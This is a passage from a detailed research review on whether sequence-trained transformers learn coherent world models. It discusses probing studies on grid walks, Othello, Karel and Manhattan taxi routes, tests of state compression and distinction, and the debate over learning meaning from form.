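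The attention mechanism gives all the moves so far about equal weight, and each move contributes one vector for its direction and another for its place in the sequence. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. After four moves right, two left, one up and one down, the average displacement is (0.25, 0), which is the position (2, 0) divided by the number of moves, 8. An untrained transformer might also average its input roughly evenly, but training makes opposite moves cancel, so "right, left" and "up, down" give the same position.

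This shortcut also works in the obstacle variant, because that variant excludes routes through obstacles and never leaves the walker in place after a blocked move. It wouldn't give the agent's position in Karel or BabyAI, where the position depends on the order of the actions.

The researchers compared variants using linear centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale. After attention, the score between well-trained models of different variants was 0.95 to 0.97. It dropped sharply after the feed-forward update. For example, the score between the plain return walk and a one-layer model of the obstacle walk fell from 0.82 to 0.43. The transformers therefore compute much the same position and time in every variant, then convert them into predictions for each variant's task.

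The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached almost the same loss, except for some of the smallest on the obstacle walk. Probes could read position, time and the next-step quantities from these networks too, but in the reverse fit, position and time accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in their activations. The transformers therefore separate the state more cleanly from the rest of the calculation, although both architectures track it.

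### Cells with the same next move

The obstacle variant tests whether a model keeps information that the next prediction doesn't need. At (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0), obstacles block moves to the left and right, leaving up and down equally likely. All three cells therefore have the same next-step probabilities, but their futures differ because only (0,0) is the endpoint.

The transformers' activations still separated these cells after attention. Across all the obstacle models, probes for position and time had an R² of 0.84 to 0.97 on held-out states. After the first feed-forward update, R² fell to between 0.08 and 0.75, so position was much harder to decode in some models once they had used it.

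Retaining the position takes the model almost no extra computation. Position affects the next move in most other cells, and the model does the same averaging everywhere, so it would need extra machinery to discard the position in these three. This is an example of the circuit sharing described in the Karel section. The finding shows that a transformer can keep more than next-step prediction requires, but it gives no reason to expect this when the extra information takes a lot of computation.

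The grid-walker paper also doesn't measure generalisation. The researchers calculated the validation loss over every possible prefix, weighted by its true probability. There are only 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and training used about 179 million samples. In the plain return walk, even the rarest sequences, eight moves in the same direction, should have appeared more than 20 times. The averaging mechanism makes it unlikely that the models memorised these cases, but the paper doesn't test longer walks or new endpoints.

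### Learning random labels for states

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results from a different test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they examined how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The tendencies that guide this generalisation are the model's inductive bias, and they call the method an inductive bias probe, although it changes the model rather than only reading its activations.

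One of their worlds is a "lattice", a line of five positions. The agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. If a model organises sequences by position and learns a new label for one of these two, it should give the other the same label.

The test has four steps:

1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending in that state share it.
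2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, then compare predictions for pairs of sequences.

The "same state" score measures how consistently sequences that end in the same state receive the same prediction. The "different state" score measures how well the predictions separate sequences that end in different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gave every sequence the same prediction would score perfectly on the first but fail the second.

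| Model | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

"Trained" here means trained on next tokens before fine-tuning. The transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello, but both of its scores were far from perfect. The LSTM, like the other recurrent models and the state-space models, did much better on the lattice. This fits the earlier point about rereading. A model must keep an exact count of the agent's moves to know when "left" becomes illegal, but only the transformer can recount them at every token.

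The untrained transformer's high Othello scores are probably due to the choice of test positions. The positions were taken at different points in 210 openings, which all use the same ten moves in different orders. The two positions in most pairs therefore have different numbers of discs, so a network could tell them apart without tracking any flips.

In a separate experiment, training on Othello moves helped a transformer with new tasks that depend on the board. After fine-tuning to judge which colour has more discs, the trained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The trained model had therefore learned something useful about the board, even though it did poorly with random labels.

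### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping states by which moves were legal next. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every token, so a model that did this would distinguish three groups instead of five states. To check, they split the "different state" score into pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On the lattice, the transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves were the same and 0.71 when they differed. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63. All five architectures separated states better when their legal moves differed.

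When models were fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board, even the boards they got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. In those cases, the models recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not every disc.

The grouping is only partial, since the models still separated many states with the same legal moves. Part of the gap could arise because states with the same legal moves tend to be similar in other ways. On the lattice, the average distance between positions 2, 3 and 4 is 1.3 steps, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves. A model that represented position perfectly as a number on a line might therefore show the same gap, because nearby numbers tend to receive similar predictions. A test with random labels counts this as a failure because it gives neighbouring positions unrelated labels. This objection doesn't explain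 the low "same state" scores, which remain the better evidence that the transformer doesn't organise new learning around the state.

Evidence from a different method supports the emphasis on legal moves. Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model and compared linear probes for squares that affected the next legal moves with probes for squares that didn't. The probes were more accurate for the relevant squares at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

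They then repeated the training run and split each update into three parts, according to how the loss reached the weights. The direct part comes from predicting the next move at the same position, and the other two correspond to pre-caching and circuit sharing, the mechanisms from the Karel section. For irrelevant squares, the direct part had no clear effect on encoding (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7), but the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and especially the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) helped the model encode them. This explains why a model can represent squares that don't affect its next move, but less well than squares that do.

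These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. Those edits tested whether the model uses discs to choose legal moves, so they concerned the part of the board that next-move training favours most. They don't show that every disc is equally well encoded, or that the model would rely on the board when learning an unrelated task.

### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

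In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly, and then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Its force predictions were poor and implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning can destroy the information it is meant to reveal. In their replication, a linear probe on the unchanged model predicted forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe on the input reached only 0.45, so the model had made force easier to read. The fine-tuning examples all had the same star mass, which may have led the model to discard information it needed for other systems.

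This is a good reason not to treat a poor result after fine-tuning as proof that the original model lacked the state. But Internò and colleagues tested only physical systems, not the lattice or Othello. Their probe was also trained on correct forces, so its success doesn't show that the model would use force by default in a new task.

The way the model receives its data also matters. Internò and colleagues report that *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that transformers could learn Newtonian physics when they predicted continuous positions, were trained with added noise and had access only to recent observations, which limits how much they can look up in the past.

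### Training a model to predict its own activations

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, change the training objective so that the activations have to summarise the past. Their method, NextLat, keeps next-token prediction but adds a small network that receives the transformer's final activation vector and the next token. It must predict the transformer's next activation vector:

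(activations now, next token) → next activations

Unlike the compositional training described earlier, this method needs no true states, because its target is the transformer's own vector. The small network has no access to previous tokens, so the current vector has to contain anything from the past that will affect the next one.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token probabilities and the predicted activations are both exactly right, the activation vector is a sufficient statistic for the whole future, which they call a belief state. In the proof, the current vector gives the probabilities of the next token, then the vector and that token together give the next vector, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. No step uses the earlier tokens, so the first vector must already contain everything in them that is relevant to predicting the future.

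In the return walk, the activations at (0,0) after two steps would have to differ from those after six. If they were the same, the small network would predict the same activations after "right" in both cases, and so the same probability for a second "right", but the correct probabilities are 0.221 and 0.213. The new objective therefore changes the incentive, but it guarantees only that the vector contains enough information for prediction. A vector that stored the entire list of moves would also satisfy the theorem, and two routes to the same state could still have different activations.

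Teoh and colleagues tested the method on random taxi routes through Manhattan and compared it with ordinary next-token training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead.

| Training | Valid new trips | Valid trips with detours | Same continuation from the same place | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
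| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

The fourth column, the continuation score, is the share of cases in which a model continued identically after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that the activations occupy. NextLat did best or equal best on every measure, but multi-token prediction, which does not guarantee a belief state, matched it on detours and came close on rank. NextLat clearly beat both alternatives only on the continuation score, where its 0.71 is still well below the perfect score of 1.

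In a second experiment, the two-layer transformer had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements whose order matters, as the order of turns and moves does in Karel. After training on 12-step sequences, it failed at 36 steps. But the small network that had learned to predict the transformer's activations, updating them one step at a time, was still more than 95% accurate at that length. The transformer's activations supported a reusable update rule, even though the transformer couldn't apply such a rule itself over longer sequences.

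Changing the architecture is another option. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) introduces transformers that learn which tokens are movements and add them up to encode position. Although these models were trained only to predict the next token, the paper reports near-perfect generalisation on tasks including two-dimensional navigation, where standard models failed.

### Is one step enough?

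In September 2026, Wang, Cai and Hong argued in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that a model trained to predict the next activations may not be able to simulate the future. Squared-error training teaches a model the average next vector, but a simulator needs the probability distribution over possible next vectors and has to remain accurate when it runs on its own output.

In their simplest example, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. The best possible one-step predictor has an error of 0.998, but the error grows to 5.10 after 16 steps because new noise enters at every step. If the rule is nonlinear, even the predicted average can be wrong. For example, if each value is the square of the previous one plus zero-mean noise with variance 1, applying the one-step average twice from 0 predicts 0, but the true average after two steps is 1.

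These two examples don't transfer directly to NextLat. Wang and colleagues aimed them at LeNEPA, a method for continuous time series in which the next vector is partly random. NextLat gives its small network the actual next token, and the tokens an ordinary transformer has received completely determine its activations. The randomness is in which token comes next, and the model predicts a probability for each one. Grid worlds with deterministic rules have the same structure.

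In a third, more relevant example, a point moves round a circle, but the predictor receives only its horizontal coordinate, which takes the same values while rising as while falling. The error after eight steps was 2.27 when the predictor received only the current value and 0.03 when it received the last eight, although training covered only one step ahead in both cases. A grid-world model that encoded the agent's cell but not its direction would face the same difficulty, because the cell alone doesn't determine where "move" leads.

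NextLat's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the small network predicts the next activations exactly. In practice, some error remains and can build up. Teoh and colleagues trained language models to predict activations one step ahead, then let the small network draft text on its own. The full model accepted about three to four drafted tokens on average before rejecting one.

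## Do the encoded states form a coherent map?

If a model has a coherent map, histories that reach the same state should allow the same continuations, and histories that reach different states should differ in at least one continuation. Even the best of the taxi models trained by Teoh and colleagues often failed the first condition, continuing differently after two routes to the same intersection. A probe might decode the correct intersection after both routes even though the model's later predictions differ.

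Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two requirements into tests that need only the model's outputs.

### Same state, same continuations

In the four-by-four world, a blocked "move" has no effect, so every list of actions is possible from every state and there is nothing to test. Suppose instead that agents never try to move into the wall or off the grid, and call such moves illegal. Two neighbouring states then compare as follows:

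| Continuation | From (1,2), facing east | From (2,2), facing east |
|---|---|---|
| Any single action | Legal | Legal |
| move, move | Legal | Illegal, because of the wall at (4,2) |
| turn right, turn right, move | Illegal, because of the edge | Legal |

Telling these states apart requires testing two actions instead of one. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if a world is described with as few states as possible, then for any two states some sequence of actions is legal from one but not the other. That sequence can be long. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states without tracking anything.

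The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states, such as "turn right" and "turn right, move" from the usual start. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, such as "move, move" in this example. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows only after the first history. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct, meaning that the continuation really is legal only after the first history. The disc-dropping model has a recall of 0 because it allows every continuation after every history.

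The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state, such as the background section's two routes to (2,3) facing north. If the model allows a continuation after one history but not the other, the pair fails. However, a model that wrongly allowed "move, move" after both routes would pass, even though the second move leaves the grid.

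A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if its probability is above 1%. For each compression pair, they sample 30 continuations of one history. The pair fails if any token in those continuations has a probability below 1% when the continuation follows the other history.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Their main experiment uses the streets of Manhattan, which form an irregular grid of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each connection has one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E", followed by an end token. It omits the intersections in between, though any of them may be the origin or destination in another sequence.

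The researchers made two datasets from the origins and destinations of real taxi rides. One contains the shortest path for each ride, and the other contains shortest paths under simulated traffic ("noisy" shortest paths). A third dataset consists of random walks, with the end of each walk as its destination. They trained a transformer with 89 million parameters on the shortest paths and one with 1.5 billion parameters on each of the other two datasets.

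| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
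| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. All three models score well on the first two measures, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But the two models trained on shortest paths fail the compression and distinction tests, and the random-walk model passes only the distinction test. It tells different states apart almost perfectly, but in half the cases it gives different continuations for the same state.

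In the detour test, each turn has a fixed chance of being replaced with another legal one, and the model has to continue from there. The shortest-path sequences average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance per turn, roughly 68% of routes would have no detour. The shortest-path model's success rate was 69%, which suggests that it failed almost every time a detour occurred. The random-walk model performed well until most of its turns were replaced. When the replacement was instead always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, its success rate fell to 51% at a 75% chance per turn.

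MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, which is an overstatement because one model handled 10% detours with no loss in performance. In the article, Vafa uses Othello to explain the advantage of random data. Random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so training on random games covers the full set of possibilities. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on compression when trained on random games and 0.00 when trained on expert games, which fits this explanation and shows that a transformer can pass the test.

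### The map drawn from the model's routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each route on the real map. Whenever a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that made the most later turns valid. It allowed only one street per direction at each intersection and limited the length of the false streets.

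The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes was incoherent. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few copying errors could have caused this, the researchers relabelled randomly chosen turns in correct routes until as many routes were wrong as in the model's output. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

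They concluded from this, the failed compression tests, and the detours that the models were very far from recovering the street map. The argument is reasonable, because a navigator with a correct map should be able to continue from wherever a detour leaves it.

A correct map with occasional errors about the taxi's position could produce a similar tangle, but the copying-error control does not cover such errors. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the route still fits the taxi's real position, so the algorithm can repair it with a short false street. If the model's encoded position jumped to a distant intersection, the later turns would all fit that intersection instead, and the repair would need a long false street across the map.

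### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same random-walk model in September 2026. They computed a "feature" for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

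They then tested whether the model uses these features by making an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the destination is one turn north of intersection X and one turn east of intersection T. When the taxi arrives at X, the researchers subtract X's feature from the activations and add T's. If the model uses the encoded position, it should now predict "east". In 200 such cases, it made the correct turn for T 93.0% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% with the features of random intersections.

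Across all the cases that could be constructed, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of intersections, more than half the time for 94.0%, and every time for 65.8%. Working at least once is a low bar, but the controls leave little doubt that the features influence the next turn. Every case places the taxi one turn from both its origin and its destination, so the cases don't test the long routes on which the model fails.

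A map must also show how streets connect intersections. The features encode which turns are legal, and the model's own output layer recovered the exact set for 99.4% of intersections. But knowing that "north" is legal doesn't reveal where it leads, so the researchers used two further tests.

In the steering test, the researchers added an intersection's feature to an averaged prompt, supplied a turn, and checked which of 4,516 candidate features grew most at the next position. That feature belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct feature was in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per direction to predict the feature of the intersection a turn would reach. On intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for shuffled answers.

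The two tests have different weaknesses. The intersection features also encode latitude and longitude very accurately, so a probe for "north" could learn to shift the coordinates northwards and pick a nearby intersection. Part of the 89.2% may therefore come from the probe's own computation. The steering test avoids this problem because the model itself carries out the transition, but its results aren't stable. As Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model, its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% between steps 30,000 and 300,000, while its probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They suggest that the averaged prompt becomes less suitable as the model changes how it uses earlier positions. They treat a high steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence of encoded streets, and the large model scores high on both tests.

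### Tracking position and choosing a direction

The random-walk model appears to update a running position rather than recount its turns from the start. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the encoded positions from earlier points in rides of about 30 turns, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping just the last six positions restored it to 91.7%. Removing random parts of the activations with the same number of dimensions had no effect. By contrast, the transformers trained on grid walks averaged all the moves so far.

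The model uses a different mechanism to choose between legal turns, which the researchers call a goal compass. Two directions in the activations encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set this bearing themselves, the taxi followed it. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Someone who saw only the failed rides might wrongly conclude that the model had no map.

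### How a good map produces illegal turns

The model fits thousands of intersection features into a small part of its activations. 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among these features, so they overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°, whereas fully separate features would be at 90°. A strong signal for one intersection therefore partly activates others. If the correct signal is weak and there is enough noise, a wrong intersection can become the most active.

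Most such errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. The intersections fall into 104 groups by their legal turns, and 91% of features are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the model confuses two intersections where only north and east are legal, its next turn will still be legal, and the earlier positions can help it correct the error. Grouping by legal moves counted as a defect in the previous section's random-label test, but here it limits the damage from mistakes.

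The protection against errors could be a by-product of grouping intersections by their legal turns, which lowers the prediction loss even if errors never need correcting. The smaller model learned which turns were legal long before it could reliably tell intersections apart, and intersections with the same legal turns were packed together most strongly early in training.

The map-drawing test, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, creates the conditions in which the correct signal is weak. Its random pairs of intersections are a median of 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The problem is worst when a taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the stress test, and they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

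Beckmann and colleagues sorted the 1,681 illegal turns they collected into four main types:

| Type | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | An intersection with a somewhat similar feature becomes most active, but has different legal turns |
| Silent slip | 24% | The correct intersection is most active, but others still promote an illegal turn |
| Full corruption | 29% | The correct signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection takes over |
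| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and the position signal is noisy |

Clearing the noise cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type. The detour test produces the same types of error. A single forced turn doesn't noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated forced turns push the taxi away from its destination until it reaches the same unfamiliar conditions.

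Unfamiliar conditions may not explain every false street. Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from trips like those in the training data, where more than 95% of routes were valid, and the maps still looked incoherent. However, these maps make a low error rate look much worse than it is because they accumulate every error. With 50,000 routes, an error rate below 5% could still add nearly 2,500 invalid routes to a map.

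### What a failed compression test means

Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the compression test. In every pair, they read the same, correct intersection from the model's activations after both routes. This is evidence that the model did not fail because its map had two different positions for one intersection.

They then kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 with destinations up to four turns away, 0.700 at 31 to 45 turns, and 0.167 at 61 or more, although they could still read the shared intersection almost every time. Longer continuations, which offer more chances to fail, can't explain the last drop, because the median continuation was about as long in those two distance groups (83 and 85 turns). The rate of illegal turns, however, rose almost eightfold.

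The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the cut-off, more than half the pairs would fail. A model could therefore score 0.50 while agreeing on nearly every turn.

The score also depends heavily on the cut-off. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, the random-walk model's compression rose from 0.16 with a cut-off of 10% to 0.99 with one of 0.0001%, so 0.50 doesn't measure how much of the map is correct. This doesn't overturn their conclusion, because no setting gave a high score on every measure. At the lowest cut-off, the model allowed so much that its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

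A high score can also be misleading. After 200 training steps, the smaller random-walk model scored 0.404, not far below its final 0.484, although only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on real streets. It presumably scored this high because it allowed the same wrong turns after both histories.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, argue that the cut-off is arbitrary and propose a test that doesn't need one. An opponent plays legal chess moves chosen to make the model reply with an illegal move. All 24 chess models they trained made illegal moves under this test. Against those trained on random games, the most effective attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. The test can prove that a model makes errors, but it is no better than a detour at identifying their cause.

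Their internal results also give reason not to generalise from one taxi model. In most of the chess models, the board state that a probe could read had no causal role in choosing the next move.

Another option is to apply the idea of compression to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the neurons active after two prompts by dividing the number active after both by the number active after either. The result should be close to 1 if the prompts lead to the same state and close to 0 if they don't. This can't replace a test of behaviour, because the taxi model still failed later even though its activations encoded the same intersection after both routes.

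### How much the repairs recover

If the map is sound and the position signal is the weak point, strengthening that signal should raise the scores. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature after every turn and repeated all three tests. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score this change closed.

| Test | Before | After | Shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
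| Stress-test rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvements support their explanation, but most of the detour failures remain. Some may have nothing to do with position, since a taxi can also stop too early. The edit may also have been too weak, or the map may have faults that the other tests didn't detect. The repair relies on a simulator that supplies the taxi's true position at every turn, so it shows that the model can use a correct position but doesn't show that the model could have maintained one by itself.

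Whether the model has a bad map or uses a good one badly affects how to fix it, though it makes little difference to someone given an illegal turn. A bad map would call for new training data about the streets, while a weak position signal might improve with training on long rides. The smaller random-walk model, which trained for six passes through the data instead of one, was no better at reading intersections but lost its position about a third as often in the stress test.

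### Shortest paths are a different case

The case for a faithful map concerns models trained on random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two models, the results were much worse:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
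| Streets, probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

On this question, the internal evidence is largely consistent with the findings of Vafa and colleagues. These models track direction but have no comparably precise map, which is consistent with their performing well on ordinary trips and failing after a single detour.

The difference is smaller than the first row suggests. A linear probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path model, and in a separate comparison Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a probe and 53.9% with averaged features. The position is therefore in the activations, but not in the form that works so well for random walks. Teleportation also raised the success rate in the shortest-path model from 3.8% to 26.8%, which is evidence that the encoded position is partly usable.

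A better training objective doesn't seem to make up for the limits of shortest-path data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models on the shortest-path data to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and in some cases also to match their own later activations. More than 99% of the routes were valid, and linear probes identified the intersection 93% to 97% of the time. Yet compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and success with 1% detours from 69% to 73%. Model and dataset size don't fully explain the results either, because the noisy shortest-path model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path model, but scored lower on compression.

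Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis. They could fairly point out that they defined recovery by the continuations a model allows, and that the random-walk model still fails by that definition. Beckmann and colleagues don't dispute the failures, but they argue that incoherent routes don't imply an incoherent internal map, and their evidence for this model is convincing. The model's output alone couldn't have settled this, because errors in the map and errors in position can lead to the same illegal turn.

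Neither Jin and Rinard nor Yun and colleagues ran a compression or distinction test, so the coherence of the Karel and BabyAI states is unknown. BabyAI gives more cause for concern because its bot's runs are more like shortest paths than random walks, and the taxi results show that a model can have a probe accuracy above 90% and a compression score of 0.10. Since BabyAI allows blocked moves, researchers would have to compare next-action probabilities instead of legality. They could take two routes to the same cell and direction, one from the bot and one with random turns, and check whether the model's predictions still agree several steps later.

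## From encoded states to "world model" and "meaning"

Jin and Rinard used Karel to draw a conclusion about a broader dispute over whether a model trained only on text can learn what the text means. Their 2023 version cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

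### The argument from traces

Their case that Karel bears on this dispute has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of a program is the collection of its traces. A trace is the sequence of states that the program passes through on one input.
2. The trained model's activations encode an abstract version of these traces.
3. The encoded states come from the model, and the probe only reads them.
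4. The model learned by predicting the next token of text, with no other source of information.
5. Training on text alone can therefore produce representations of meaning.

The first premise follows a standard approach in the theory of programming languages. Jin and Rinard add that beginners who can trace a program accurately tend to be able to explain it too, and that experts rely on tracing to find errors. But a program's traces cover every possible input, while the probes read states for only the five grids in the prompt. The activations therefore encode at most a small sample of the program's meaning under this definition. The model also handles new grids, so it can evidently produce such samples for many inputs, but this ability does not show that any one set of activations encodes more than a small sample.

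The second premise depends on how much of a trace an abstract version must keep. The three probed features omit the markers, and a model can't update these features without also using the map. High probe scores therefore don't show that the model executes the program on abstract states alone. The scores are also well short of perfect.

The probe controls discussed earlier bear on the third premise. They are good evidence that training made the true states easier to read, but they don't show how much of the computation the probe itself performs. The dispute about meaning is mostly over the first and fourth premises.

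### Bender and Koller's objection

Bender and Koller (*Climbing towards NLU*, 2020) argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, that is, from text without anything the text refers to. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. It can learn which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen life on land. Bender and Koller doubt that it could take over one side of the conversation for long.

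They also separate an expression's standing meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. Karel provides no evidence about the second, because its programs were generated randomly and no one intended to communicate anything by them. Anyone who thinks meaning requires a speaker's intention will therefore reject the first premise, however well the model tracks the robot.

In a second thought experiment, which is closer to Karel, a learner receives only a large amount of source code and must then do the work of a compiler. Bender and Koller argue that this is difficult and perhaps impossible, because the code doesn't contain information about how to interpret it.

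If the training text had contained only random Karel programs, without any grids, no learner could have worked out which operation moves the robot. All five operations are equally common at every point, so swapping "move" and "turnLeft" throughout would leave the statistics of the text unchanged. Code written by people would contain more evidence of what the operations do, since programmers have little reason to write a right turn followed immediately by a left turn.

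### Do the grids already supply the meaning?

The real training text does include pairs of grids, and each pair works like a unit test, which checks that a program gives the right result on a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with unit tests, but they say its developers would have to equip it with "the ability to identify and interpret unit tests".

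Jin and Rinard reply that nobody gave their model this ability. It received grids and programs as one stream of tokens and was trained with the same objective throughout. Nobody explicitly specified that some tokens depict a robot, that a token eight places later represents the cell below, or that running the program on the first grid produces the second. If the activations do encode program states, then a model can learn to exploit unit tests without a mechanism built for that purpose, and that part of the objection fails.

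But this reply doesn't show that form is enough without any tests. In Karel, a program refers to a grid, and the text contains a nearly complete drawing of that grid before and after every run. These drawings make up about 98% of the tokens. A defender of Bender and Koller can say that the text already pairs expressions with what they refer to, so the fourth premise is true only in a weak sense.

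The disagreement therefore depends on what "text alone" means. If it means that the model receives only uninterpreted tokens, Karel is a fair test and counts against Bender and Koller's claim. If it means that the data contain nothing that corresponds to the meaning, Karel doesn't test their claim. The second reading is closer to their octopus example, in which the octopus hears people talk about coconuts but never receives a picture of one.

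### What a perfect learner could extract

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the question about tests. It considers a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as a programmer might write "assert x == 3". The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, given the context and any two representations, can always decide whether the two expressions are equal.

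Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property they call strong transparency. In a language of sums, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, from short to long, and queries whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and stores that string's place in the order. Repeating the process for "5+3" gives the same number, which shows that the two expressions are equal. This method works for every strongly transparent language.

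The second theorem shows that it can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that check whether a number *n*, written in the program, is smaller than a secret number *m* that does not appear there. The secret number may be infinite, in which case the answer is always "True". Suppose the learner asks about many values of *n*, the largest being 100, and the answer is "True" each time. The secret number could then be either infinite or 101, and the answers in these two cases differ for every *n* from 101 upwards. Asking about larger numbers leaves the same problem for numbers larger still, so no finite number of questions is enough.

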